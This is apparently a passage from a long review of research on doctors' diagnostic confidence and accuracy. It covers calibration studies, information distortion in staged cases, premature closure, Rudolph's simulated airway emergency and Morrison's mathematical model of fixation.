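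*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) reports that scholars of clinical judgment almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence. Subtracting nine points from every rating the headache doctors gave would remove their average overconfidence, but it would not change the four-point difference, so the doctors would be no better at picking out the cases to check.

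Other studies have found similarly small differences in confidence between right and wrong answers. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it was not. It was among their top three in only 42% of cases. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* surveyed 898 medical students and clinicians with questions about vaccine efficacy, *p*-values and test results. It found that they were also overconfident, but somewhat more confident when they were right.

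Confidence followed difficulty more closely in a Swedish study of ear infections than it did among Meyer's internists. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. For each photograph, participants chose between an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, and a normal ear, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They recognised 77% of the acute infections, 67% of the normal ears and 46% of the cases of fluid without acute infection. Their average confidence was 4.3, 3.9 and 3.5 respectively.

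Participants then saw the same photographs again with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestions up, and for three of the photographs they were wrong. Participants had already found these three difficult, getting 41% of them right without suggestions, with an average confidence of 3.2, compared with 67% and 4.0 for the other photographs. The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy to 25%, but average confidence stayed at 3.2, so participants had sensed that the photographs were difficult but not that the bad advice was making their answers worse.

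Dentists also tend to be right more often when they are more confident. Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, gave 252 people seven cases, each with a short history, a photograph and five possible diagnoses. Each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale went with about 1.27 times the odds of a right answer, after allowing for differences between cases and between participants. The odds of being right were therefore about 2.6 times as high for an answer rated 8 as for one rated 4.

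One case, a facial palsy (paralysis of one side of the face), broke the pattern. Only 35% of participants got it right. Participants' average confidence was 6.3, slightly higher than for a case of shingles that 54% got right. Most recognised that the patient's face was paralysed, but some chose the wrong side. The healthy muscles pull the mouth towards their own side, so the normal side can look like the abnormal one. To someone who makes this mistake, everything in the photograph seems to fit the wrong answer.

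Some correlations between confidence and accuracy don't measure whether people can spot their own errors. In *Periodontal precision*, Ali, Charde and colleagues (2025) asked 314 dentists and dental students to classify gum disease in four patients. They found a correlation of 0.36 between each person's average confidence and average accuracy. For example, a specialist might rate their confidence as 8 on every case and get three of the four right, while a student rates theirs as 4 on every case and gets one right. The specialist is more confident and more accurate, but neither person's ratings show which diagnoses are wrong. The correlation could help a patient choose between two dentists, but it wouldn't help a dentist decide which of the day's diagnoses to check.

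### What experience changes

If expertise helps doctors notice when their reasoning is going wrong, specialists should be better than beginners at telling their right diagnoses from their wrong ones. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* with nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and qualified dermatologists. For each of 50 photographs of skin conditions, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, and decided whether to do nothing, order a test, consult a colleague or start treatment.

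The researchers measured discrimination with a statistic called gamma, which compares a person's confidence in each right answer with their confidence in each wrong one. Among the pairs that differ in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right answer had the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. A gamma of 0.35 means the right answer had the higher confidence in about two thirds of those pairs.

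| | Medical students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 14.8 points | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gamma, confidence and the decision to act or do nothing | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right. The residents' and dermatologists' confidence was a better guide, but the difference between those two groups was small enough to be chance, and their answers were about equally accurate. However, the dermatologists' decisions about what to do next followed their confidence much more closely than the residents' did. This is some evidence for the third link in the claim, that experts act on their doubts. It is imperfect evidence, because "acting" included starting treatment, which a doctor may do because they are sure, as well as ordering a test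 or asking a colleague.

Dermatologists were also less accurate when they took longer to answer. They were right about 80% of the time on their fastest answers and 50% on their slowest. Their confidence fell as they took longer, so they seem to have noticed some of the drop in accuracy. Even so, all the groups were overconfident, and their doubts did not always lead to a safe recommendation. In 12% of the responses to ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, participants both missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing.

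People who discriminate well may also make better use of colleagues. *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?* measured discrimination in 187 pathologists who interpreted skin biopsies and 115 who interpreted breast biopsies. According to Helm and colleagues, the pathologists who discriminated better were more inclined to ask for a second opinion or another check on diagnoses that were wrong.

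In one simulation study, experienced nurses were more confident than student nurses but no more accurate. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, put 34 experienced nurses, who had worked for 12 years on average, and 63 student nurses in a mock hospital room with a computerised mannequin and a monitor. In each of 25 scenarios, the participants judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event such as a cardiac arrest. The experienced nurses were right 73.5% of the time and the students 73.7%, but the experienced nurses' average confidence was 80% and the students' 73%. On discrimination, a 0 to 1 measure of how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, the experienced nurses scored 0.192 and the students 0.198.

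Both groups were overconfident in difficult scenarios and underconfident in easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. In the difficult scenarios, a standard warning score, calculated from signs such as pulse and blood pressure, did not match what had happened to the real patient. A nurse could read those signs correctly and still give the wrong answer, so some of this overconfidence, as with the rare disease, came from good reasoning about misleading cases.

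Experience did not clearly improve discrimination among doctors either. In Friedman's study, faculty were more accurate than residents but no better at knowing when they were right. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority on discrimination, although with 52 doctors they could have missed a modest one. Doctors who were more accurate on the headache cases discriminated slightly better (correlation 0.29). Together with the dermatology results, this suggests that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and that more years of practice may add little.

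That explanation is not settled. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which calibration improved with years of education but not with medical knowledge. They also found studies in which experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence to match. The results may vary because some clinicians get better feedback than others, and feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition.

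### What written cases leave out

Text descriptions of patients are the most common method in this research, used in 57% of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed. They are quick to administer and have a known answer. But someone has already chosen which facts to include, so a doctor can't go wrong by failing to ask a question or examine the patient. These experiments mostly test how doctors interpret information that someone else has collected.

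The doctor also can't see the patient, whose colour, breathing or manner might contradict a diagnosis that seems right on paper. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than with a written version, so written cases may overstate clinicians' accuracy and raise their confidence. Lakhlifi and colleagues suggest that confidence might be better calibrated with real patients or actors.

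A wrong answer to a written case harms nobody, but on a ward, the fear of missing something serious might make a doctor doubt more, or a long queue of patients might discourage the doctor from dwelling on that doubt. A nurse may also question the plan, or a second doctor may reach a different diagnosis, as happened with some of the critically ill children. Only one of the 77 studies in the review looked at confidence in group decisions. It found that a panel of specialists from several disciplines was more confident and better calibrated than a single clinician.

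Studies on real wards have found that clinicians are less confident during busy shifts and when other tasks interrupt them. But researchers there often don't know the correct diagnosis, and without it they can't tell whether the clinicians' accuracy also dropped, which would make their lower confidence appropriate.

Asking doctors how sure they are is also artificial. Ashley Meyer, who led the study of the 118 internists, told CRICO that doctors may be used to making a decision and moving on. A doctor who rates a diagnosis 6 out of 10 in an experiment might not have thought about their confidence at all in a clinic. Lakhlifi and colleagues add that asking for a rating can change the answer, either by prompting people to reflect or by distracting them. Experts are said to have doubts without being asked, so it is not encouraging that their ratings give only a weak signal when they are asked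 directly.

With a written case, a doctor also can't wait a day to see whether the fever falls or the treatment works, as they could in practice. Most experiments measure confidence when the doctor gives a diagnosis or shortly afterwards. Only five of the 77 studies recorded it before the final diagnosis, so nearly all of them have no measurements from the period when a doctor's doubt should be growing if the claim is right.

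## Experiments that reveal a case one piece at a time

Researchers can test whether doubt grows along a chain of reasoning by revealing a case in instalments and asking for a judgment and a confidence rating after each one. If experts notice when their reasoning is going wrong, those whose answers aren't improving should not become more confident, and those whose first idea was wrong should lose confidence as evidence against it accumulates.

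The best-known experiment of this kind appears in Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). The 32 participants were eight practising clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students. They read one man's life history in four instalments: a few basic facts, then his childhood, his school and college years, and his adult life. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Every question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

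| | Instalment 1 | Instalment 2 | Instalment 3 | Instalment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| Answers right | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |

Overconfidence grew from 7 points to 25. Participants changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second instalment and about 8 after the fourth, so they weren't just repeating their first answers. They were settling on answers, but the number they got right didn't increase.

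Oskamp's participants failed to notice that the extra pages weren't helping them with these questions. People naturally expect to know someone better after reading more about them, and Oskamp did not plant evidence against anyone's first impression. Meyer's internists went through a medical version of the same procedure, reading their cases in four stages.

Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, used the staged design with illnesses, but tested 86 American undergraduates rather than doctors. Each student saw six invented patients whose symptoms appeared in three stages. At each stage the student chose one of four illnesses and rated their confidence. Accuracy did not clearly change as symptoms accumulated. Overconfidence rose from 15 points to 21, but a rise that small could be chance, so the experiment only weakly supports Oskamp's result. The students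 did settle on one answer, as Oskamp's participants had. Another illness tied with the chosen one for the highest confidence in 34% of trials at the first stage and in 20% at the last.

The students' overconfidence depended more on how much they knew than on how much of the case they had seen. One group studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, another kept the sheet throughout, and a third never saw it. The five-minute group was overconfident by 16 points more than the group without the sheet. About nine of those points came from lower accuracy and about seven from higher confidence. In further cases, the students could choose whether to see more symptoms. After the first stage, the five-minute group asked for more in 42% of cases and the other two groups in 60%. The comparison between the groups may not apply to doctors, who know far more than anyone can learn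 in five minutes.

### How a leading diagnosis changes the evidence

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate if they read each new finding as support for what they already think. Psychologists call this information distortion. *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) measured it in 102 family doctors.

Each doctor read about three patients, each with two possible diagnoses. A breathless patient, for example, had either chronic lung disease or heart failure. Each case opened with a "steer", a set of findings that clearly favoured one diagnosis, and the researchers varied which one. Neutral findings followed, which supported both diagnoses equally. After each finding, the doctor marked on a 21-point scale how far it favoured one diagnosis or the other, and on a second scale which diagnosis now seemed more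 likely. In the last case, the neutral findings were followed by findings against the diagnosis the steer had favoured.

To measure distortion, the researchers needed to know how doctors would rate the same findings without a diagnosis in mind. They asked a control group of 36 physicians to rate all the findings in random order, with each finding attached to a different patient, so these doctors never saw enough about any one patient to lean towards a diagnosis. Distortion is the difference between a doctor's rating of a finding and the control group's average rating of it. It is positive if the difference favours whichever diagnosis the doctor thought more likely just before reading the finding.

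Suppose the control group places a finding half a point towards heart failure. A doctor who already leans towards heart failure places it two points towards heart failure, a distortion of 1.5 points. Another doctor, who leans towards lung disease, places the same finding one point towards lung disease, which is also a distortion of 1.5 points, but in the opposite direction.

The doctors distorted the findings, and did so more when they believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis. For each extra point of belief, distortion of the next finding was about 0.3 points higher. Distortion averaged 1.04 among doctors with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the others. This is one of the few results in which long practice goes with better handling of evidence, although both averages are small on a 21-point scale. Kostopoulou and colleagues add that the more experienced doctors also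 seemed to start with weaker beliefs.

Some of this distortion may be good reasoning, because a finding can mean different things in different patients. The control doctors knew only a patient's sex, approximate age and complaint, while the other doctors had already read several findings about the same patient. But the researchers had chosen findings that supported both diagnoses equally, and the other doctors still tended to read them as favouring whichever diagnosis they thought more likely at the time.

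Among the doctors who had followed the steer, 56% still favoured it after reading the opposing findings, which is only slightly more than one would expect if the order of the findings had no effect. The findings that opposed one doctor's steer were the ones that had steered another doctor the opposite way, so by the end every doctor had read the same findings about that patient, but in a different order. If order had made no difference, each doctor would have reached the same conclusion whichever way the researchers had steered them, and about half would have ended on the side of their steer by chance.

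The link between distortion and commitment is better evidence. Doctors who distorted information more were more likely to keep to the diagnosis they had been steered toward, with an odds ratio of 1.4, but the confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 1.79, so the true relationship could be very weak.

### A worked example

Distortions of this kind are small for any one finding, but they multiply across findings. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

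A doctor is choosing between diagnoses A and B, and the first findings make A three times as likely as B. The odds are 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance of A. Four neutral findings follow, and then two that count against A. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the number by which it multiplies the odds. It is 1 for a neutral finding, and here it is one third for each opposing finding. A doctor who reads everything correctly ends with

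3 × 1⁴ × ⅓ × ⅓ = ⅓

or odds of 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance of A.

Another doctor takes each neutral finding as slightly in favour of A, at 1.3 to 1, and thinks each opposing finding only halves the odds. This doctor ends with

3 × 1.3⁴ × ½ × ½ ≈ 2.14

which is a 68% chance of A.

| | Chance of A, read correctly | Chance of A, read with distortion |
|---|---|---|
| After the first findings | 75% | 75% |
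| After four neutral findings | 75% | 90% |
| After one opposing finding | 50% | 81% |
| After two opposing findings | 25% | 68% |

Neither mistake alone would have kept A in front. If the doctor distorted only the neutral findings, they would put the chance of A at 49%, and if they distorted only the opposing findings, they would put it at 43%. Together, the two mistakes lead the doctor to think A is twice as likely as B, when B is three times as likely as A.

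The second doctor still feels some doubt, since confidence in the diagnosis has dropped from 90% to 68%. But the doubt that should have overturned the diagnosis never built up, because the way the doctor interpreted each finding removed it. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help, because 68% is the right answer given those interpretations.

In the earlier example of ten steps that are each 95% reliable, a doctor could work out how uncertain the conclusion is by combining the figures. With distortion, the figures are already wrong before the doctor combines them. The example also assumes that the bias is constant, but Kostopoulou and colleagues found that it grows as doctors believe more strongly in a diagnosis. Models of how doctors become fixated during emergencies include the same feedback.

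### Playing down the rival

A doctor can favour the leading diagnosis by exaggerating how well a finding supports it or by playing down how well the finding supports the alternative. The 21-point scale doesn't show which of these happened, because a mark towards heart failure is also a mark away from lung disease. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) used the same three patients but gave doctors a separate 11-point scale for each diagnosis.

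In the first experiment, 96 family doctors and trainees read the cases and 43 others served as controls. The doctors overrated support for the leading diagnosis by 0.20 points, which could be chance, but underrated support for its rival by 0.89. A second experiment compared 85 doctors' ratings with those they gave the same findings in random order a month earlier or later. The figures were similar, at 0.09 and 0.82. Individual doctors varied in the first experiment, where 31 of the 96 mainly underrated the rival, 17 mainly overrated the leading diagnosis, and the other 48 showed no clear difference.

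Nurek and colleagues suggest that training may explain the pattern, since doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses and then rule some out. A doctor who works this way can be roughly right about how well a finding fits the leading diagnosis but wrong about how well it fits the other disease. To notice the error, the doctor would have to ask about the other disease, because asking "Does this finding fit what I think the patient has?" would reveal little.

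The doctors' belief after the opening findings was the strongest predictor of their belief after the neutral ones. Distortion had a smaller influence, explaining a further 8% to 13% of the variation in the first experiment.

The doctors also revised more readily than those in the 2012 experiment. In the last case, 81 of the 96 at first favoured the diagnosis that the researchers had steered them towards. After reading the opposing findings, only 33% of the 96 favoured it, and 54% favoured the opposing diagnosis. At most 40% of the 81 could therefore have kept their first diagnosis, compared with 56% in 2012. The second experiment gave almost the same result. If the order of the findings had made no difference, about half the doctors would have ended up favouring the diagnosis they were steered towards. These doctors therefore seem to have given more weight to the latest findings than to the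 first ones, which is the reverse of anchoring.

The two teams used the same cases, and their procedures differed mainly in the rating scales. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, examined whether such scales influence the distortion they are meant to measure. Rating every finding against the rival diagnosis may keep that diagnosis in a doctor's mind. If so, doctors who are not using rating scales could be less willing to change their minds than the 2014 figures suggest.

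### One patient, two stories

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose what the doctors read. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, 2009), 84 family doctors could ask for whatever they wanted to know about a 60-year-old man with chest pain. The pain began when he lifted a washing machine, and he thought he had pulled a muscle. Doctors who asked learned that it came on when he gardened, stopped when he rested, was getting worse, and had spread to his right arm. His father had had a heart attack at 65, and some muscles between the man's ribs were tender.

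The evidence was fairly balanced between a strained muscle and a heart problem. Because a heart problem could kill the patient, the doctors should have investigated it even if a strain seemed more likely. But 47 of the 84 doctors diagnosed only a muscular cause, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers. Most of the 45 did not arrange to see him again.

These 45 doctors asked for less information than the others (16 items against 20) and spent less time on the case (6.5 minutes against 9). Only 37% asked for an ECG, compared with 82% of the doctors who seriously considered a heart problem, but they were more likely to ask to press on the man's chest, which would reveal a sore muscle.

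The researchers then took 52 of the doctors back through the case and asked how they had interpreted each finding. All of them had considered the heart and knew that pain which comes with exertion and goes with rest is typical of heart disease. The doctors who had settled on a strain fitted these facts into their explanation. They reasoned that gardening did not count as exertion, that the pain came from using the injured muscle, and that rest relieved it because rest relieves any sprain. One explained the worsening pain by saying that a torn muscle "can get worse before it gets better". A doctor in the other group thought that a pulled muscle would improve or stay the same.

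A finding that does not fit is one of the most likely triggers for doubt, and Schön's account of skilled practice depends on practitioners being surprised by such findings. These doctors had several in front of them but found a sensible-sounding explanation for each, so none surprised them. Their certainty in their main diagnosis averaged 71 out of 100, compared with 61 for the doctors who seriously considered a heart problem. It was highest, at 78, among those who sent the man home without mentioning a follow-up. The groups were small and these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the doctors taking the greater risk felt more doubt.

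Reviewing the case did not make the doctors doubt their diagnosis either. The interviewer replayed every request and answer without suggesting that anything was wrong, and none of the 52 doctors changed their diagnosis. Rereading the evidence may therefore do little for someone who still has the same explanation in mind.

The interviews have a weakness, which Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. The doctors had already made their decisions, so they may have been justifying them rather than remembering how they reached them. It is also unclear whether the diagnosis shaped how doctors read the evidence or the reading came first. A doctor who sincerely thinks gardening is light work, for example, could diagnose a strain for that reason. Some of the misreading came from a lack of knowledge. Of the 40 doctors who asked where the pain spread, only seven recognised that pain in the right arm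 can come from the heart.

Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, partly addressed this problem by asking for a diagnosis before the search began. They gave 148 family doctors a brief description of a patient who had either a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one. The doctors chose between the two, then clicked labelled buttons to reveal findings, rating each finding as it appeared.

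A doctor's first choice predicted the final one, and in a statistical analysis, how the doctor read the findings in between accounted for this link entirely. Unlike in the 2009 study, doctors who reached different conclusions had looked at similar numbers of findings. The evidence could not rule out the serious disease, yet 70% of the doctors who ended with the harmless diagnosis did not refer the patient to a specialist, compared with 3% of those who ended with the serious one. The doctors had chosen their own starting point, so some other difference between them, such as what they knew about the two diseases, could explain both the first choice and the later readings.

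The time people take is another clue to what they feel. They would probably slow down if they were torn between two diagnoses and speed up if they had stopped considering alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, compared these two explanations by adding a prominent but misleading finding to cases that 58 medical students were diagnosing. They concluded in favour of premature closure, which predicts less time on a misleading case. The 2009 study fits this too, since the doctors who settled on a strain finished sooner.

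### When doctors change their minds

Doctors become less certain when the evidence becomes less clear. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave 194 family doctors short descriptions of two patients and asked for a diagnosis of each. The doctors then read further details that fitted the obvious diagnosis but could also suggest a different one. Their certainty in their first diagnosis fell by an average of 0.85 points on a ten-point scale, and in 48% of cases they changed the diagnosis or added another. For one patient, each doctor also saw a list of possible diagnoses before reading the further details, but the list made no clear difference.

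The doctors' doubt grew during the case, as the claim about experts predicts. But the more certain they were at first, the less their certainty fell and the less often they changed their diagnosis. This is partly reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a diagnosis should need stronger evidence to give it up. However, these doctors had all read the same short description, so the surer ones did not have better grounds in the case itself.

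In a second experiment, 248 family doctors could ask for up to seven more findings, which the researchers had designed to have little bearing on the diagnosis. Doctors who started with a harmless diagnosis became more confident in it, by 1.24 points on average, while those who started with a serious one became less confident, by 0.41. Kourtidis and colleagues attribute the increase partly to biased interpretation, but the doctors may have interpreted some of the findings correctly. The findings included a normal heart tracing and the absence of blood in the stool, which count at least slightly against heart disease and bowel cancer. The 2009 study had listed a normal heart tracing as evidence for a muscular cause.

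Doctors who were more certain at the start again changed their diagnosis less often. They also asked for fewer findings and rated the ones they saw as more supportive. Confidence may therefore affect how much evidence doctors seek as well as how they interpret it. In *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (2016), researchers followed doctors' confidence in each disease they suspected, and the doctors rated two thirds of their final diagnoses "practically certain". It is still unclear why they stopped looking. If doctors stop when they feel certain, those who distort the evidence will stop too soon.

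In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) gave 25 medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty internists four complex cases designed to force them to revise their diagnoses. The first four rounds of information narrowed the likely diagnoses, and findings from the fifth round onwards were inconsistent with the earlier ones. Faculty were no more accurate than students. At every level of training, those who did well kept more diagnoses on their list, asked for more rounds of information, and switched their leading diagnosis when the evidence went against it.

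The link between switching and accuracy is partly built into the design, because when a case suggests the wrong diagnosis for four rounds, most people who get it right will have had to change their minds. The link is therefore not a good reason for doctors to switch more readily in general, which could do harm when the first impression is correct.

In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) showed 256 practising physicians a video of a patient with signs of coronary heart disease, along with symptoms of stress and stomach trouble. The physicians gave a first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. According to a summary on the emergency medicine website ALiEM, 66% of the more experienced physicians had correctly named heart disease by the halfway point, compared with 55% of the less experienced.

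How certain the physicians were of their first impression did not predict whether they changed it. In Kourtidis and colleagues' experiments, less certain physicians did change their minds more often, as expected if doubt drives revision. Those experiments used short written cases and counted adding a second diagnosis as a change, while Eva and colleagues counted only a change in the most likely diagnosis. Doubt might be enough to make a physician add a diagnosis but not replace the most likely one.

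Less experienced physicians were more likely to change their minds, but this did not help them. They were about as likely as experienced physicians to move from a wrong first impression to heart disease, and more likely to start with heart disease and then abandon it.

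## Simulated emergencies in which doctors must act

The doctors in the staged experiments only had to give an opinion. In an emergency, a doctor has to start treatment before the cause is clear, and much of the later evidence comes from how the patient responds. The patient may also get worse while the doctor thinks. Researchers study these situations in simulators, which range from computer programs to fully staffed operating theatres with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

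Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, used a simulated operating theatre to study 39 anaesthesia residents from several teaching hospitals who were well advanced in their training. Each was called in to take over the anaesthetic for a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. A tube carried air to her lungs, but too little was getting through, and her blood oxygen was slowly falling. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too small a dose of muscle relaxant could each have explained the problem, but some other finding contradicted each one. The real cause was mucus that the patient had breathed out, which partly blocked the tube. Treatment for anything else brought no lasting improvement.

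The scenario lasted about 25 minutes. Rudolph tracked what the doctors said and did, went through the video with them afterwards, and sorted them into four groups. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give the figures:

| | Stalled | Fixated | Jumping between diagnoses | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
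| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps per diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The two stalled doctors could hardly form a diagnosis and did almost nothing. The fixated doctors quickly found a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept coming back to it, often repeating the same treatment. The largest group, 17 doctors, thought of many plausible diagnoses but moved on from each before testing it properly, which Rudolph calls diagnostic vagabonding. The adaptive doctors considered nearly as many diagnoses, but they worked through the standard steps for each one and moved on when those steps failed.

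Nobody in the group that jumped between diagnoses solved the problem, so being ready to abandon a diagnosis helped no more than refusing to. If these doctors doubted every diagnosis, their doubt could not have helped them choose which one to keep. But Rudolph did not measure confidence, so their doubt is an inference from what they said and did. A doctor might also switch diagnoses out of panic, or because each new idea seems better than the last.

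Rudolph grouped the doctors by how they behaved, so it is unsurprising that those she called adaptive averaged more steps per diagnosis. The difference between the groups in who solved the problem is more informative, although she knew the outcomes when she sorted the doctors, and two of the nine adaptive doctors did not clear the tube. More skilled residents may also have been better at both following the steps and recognising a blocked tube.

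Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in reflection, communication and metacognition, not from a lack of technical knowledge. She writes that the shift from acting on a diagnosis to questioning it "is not natural; it requires intelligent effort". If she is right, doctors cannot count on themselves to question a diagnosis unprompted.

### Two ways of failing to revise

Researchers had described fixation in emergencies well before Rudolph's study. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, define it as sticking with an inappropriate judgment or action despite opportunities to revise it. The first assessment is usually reasonable given what the person knows at the time. It becomes a fixation when the person doesn't revise it after the situation changes or new evidence arrives.

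Véronique De Keyser and David Woods identified three patterns of error in 1990. In "this and nothing else", people stick to one strategy and may repeat the same action or check the same instrument several times. In "everything is OK", they discount the signs that anything is wrong. In "everything but that", they move between many explanations without considering the right one.

People in the first of these patterns often notice that their actions are having no effect, but they do not change their strategy. They receive and register the warning signal but fail at the third link, acting on it. Someone who thinks "everything is OK" fails earlier, because they never recognize the contrary evidence as a warning.

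From the outside, "everything but that" looks much like the behaviour of Rudolph's 17 jumping doctors, yet De Keyser and Woods classed it as a fixation and Rudolph treated jumping as the opposite of fixation. The two descriptions differ on what has gone wrong. Someone who never thinks of the right diagnosis needs a new idea, but someone who thinks of it and drops it too early needs to stay with it for longer, and more new ideas could make matters worse. Woods and Cook describe a similar trade-off in *Perspectives on Human Error*. People whose attention is too hard to interrupt miss important changes, while those who are too easily interrupted never form a coherent picture of the situation.

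### A model of belief that feeds on itself

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of a single doctor to show how both failures could come from the same process. The doctor has a leading diagnosis with a plausibility *P*, from 0 (no belief) to 1 (complete belief). At every moment the doctor is testing and treating, updating *P*, and developing a rival diagnosis.

Evidence becomes available only as the doctor completes the steps. *C* is the plausibility that the results so far actually support. For the first diagnosis, *C* starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is right or 0 if it is wrong, reaching that value only when all the steps are done. Halfway through the steps for a wrong diagnosis, *C* is 0.25.

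The doctor pays less attention to this evidence as belief in the diagnosis grows:

weight on cues = (1 − *P*)^*e*

The exponent *e* sets how much the doctor's belief reduces the weight they give the evidence. If *e* is 0, the doctor always gives the evidence full weight. The larger *e* is, the faster the weight falls as *P* rises.

Belief then moves towards a target:

target = *C* × weight + (1 − weight)

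The target is a weighted average of *C* and 1, where 1 stands for the assumption that the diagnosis is correct. Any weight the doctor takes away from the evidence therefore goes to the diagnosis. This is the same kind of feedback as the information distortion researchers measured in family doctors, but here it has an exact form.

The table shows the target for a doctor whose belief is currently 0.5, at the three values of *e* that Morrison and colleagues used.

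| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on cues | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Target before any steps (*C* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Target with half the steps done, diagnosis wrong (*C* = 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Target with all the steps done, diagnosis wrong (*C* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Target with half the steps done, diagnosis right (*C* = 0.75) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

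When *e* is 1, the weight is simply 1 − *P*, and the target becomes

*C*(1 − *P*) + *P* = *P* + *C*(1 − *P*)

Neither *C* nor 1 − *P* can be negative, so the target is never below *P*, and no evidence can lower the doctor's belief. Results that count completely against the diagnosis only stop belief from rising further. Belief has already risen a long way by the time those results arrive, because it adjusts faster than the evidence comes in. With the model's standard settings, belief in a wrong diagnosis rises from 0.5 to about 0.86 in eight minutes and to about 0.93 in 25, so the doctor would grow more confident while the patient's oxygen fell.

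The other part of the model is the rival diagnosis. Its plausibility starts at 0 and grows the longer the problem goes unsolved. It grows more slowly when the doctor believes strongly in the leading diagnosis. If the rival becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts on its first step. A new rival then starts to gain plausibility. In the main simulations, only the fourth diagnosis is correct.

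At *e* = 0.5, the model behaves like the adaptive doctors. Belief in the first diagnosis rises to about 0.58 in the first three minutes, before there is much evidence against it. It then falls as results come in, and after about four minutes belief in the rival diagnosis is higher. The second and third diagnoses follow the same pattern. When the doctor reaches the fourth, the results support it, and belief in it keeps rising and stays above belief in any rival.

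A doctor with *e* = 0.15 is more open to evidence but drops the correct diagnosis. The doctor rejects each wrong diagnosis faster, in about two and a half minutes. The fourth diagnosis, which is correct, then starts with a plausibility of about 0.45, and this rises because the early results are favourable. However, the rival's plausibility rises faster, although the doctor hasn't tested it at all. After about four and a half minutes, the doctor drops the correct diagnosis with less than half of its steps done, when its plausibility is about 0.64 and still rising.

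This doctor would find it hard to notice their mistake, because each switch looks like open-mindedness and nothing they have seen counts against the diagnosis they are leaving. The remedy in the model is to get the evidence sooner. The steps take eight minutes by default. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007), an earlier version of the work, Morrison and colleagues found that cutting this to less than about seven minutes was enough for the doctor with *e* = 0.15 to keep the correct diagnosis.

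### How far to trust the model

Morrison and colleagues conclude that some self-confirming belief is useful. *From the Archives*, their short summary of the version published in 2009, even calls confirmation bias "helpful for adaptive problem solving". In the model, the bias helps by keeping a diagnosis in place long enough for the doctor to test it. But a doctor could do the same without the bias, by reading every result correctly and still deciding to finish the planned tests before switching diagnoses. This is close to what the adaptive residents did.

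The model reproduces Rudolph's groups, but this is weak evidence for it because she and her colleagues built it from the same 39 doctors and adjusted its settings to fit them. They acknowledge that other explanations would fit too. For example, a doctor could become fixated because new diagnoses come to mind too slowly, with no change in how they read the evidence. The researchers write that, with so little data and so many possible models, they can't determine which explanation is right.

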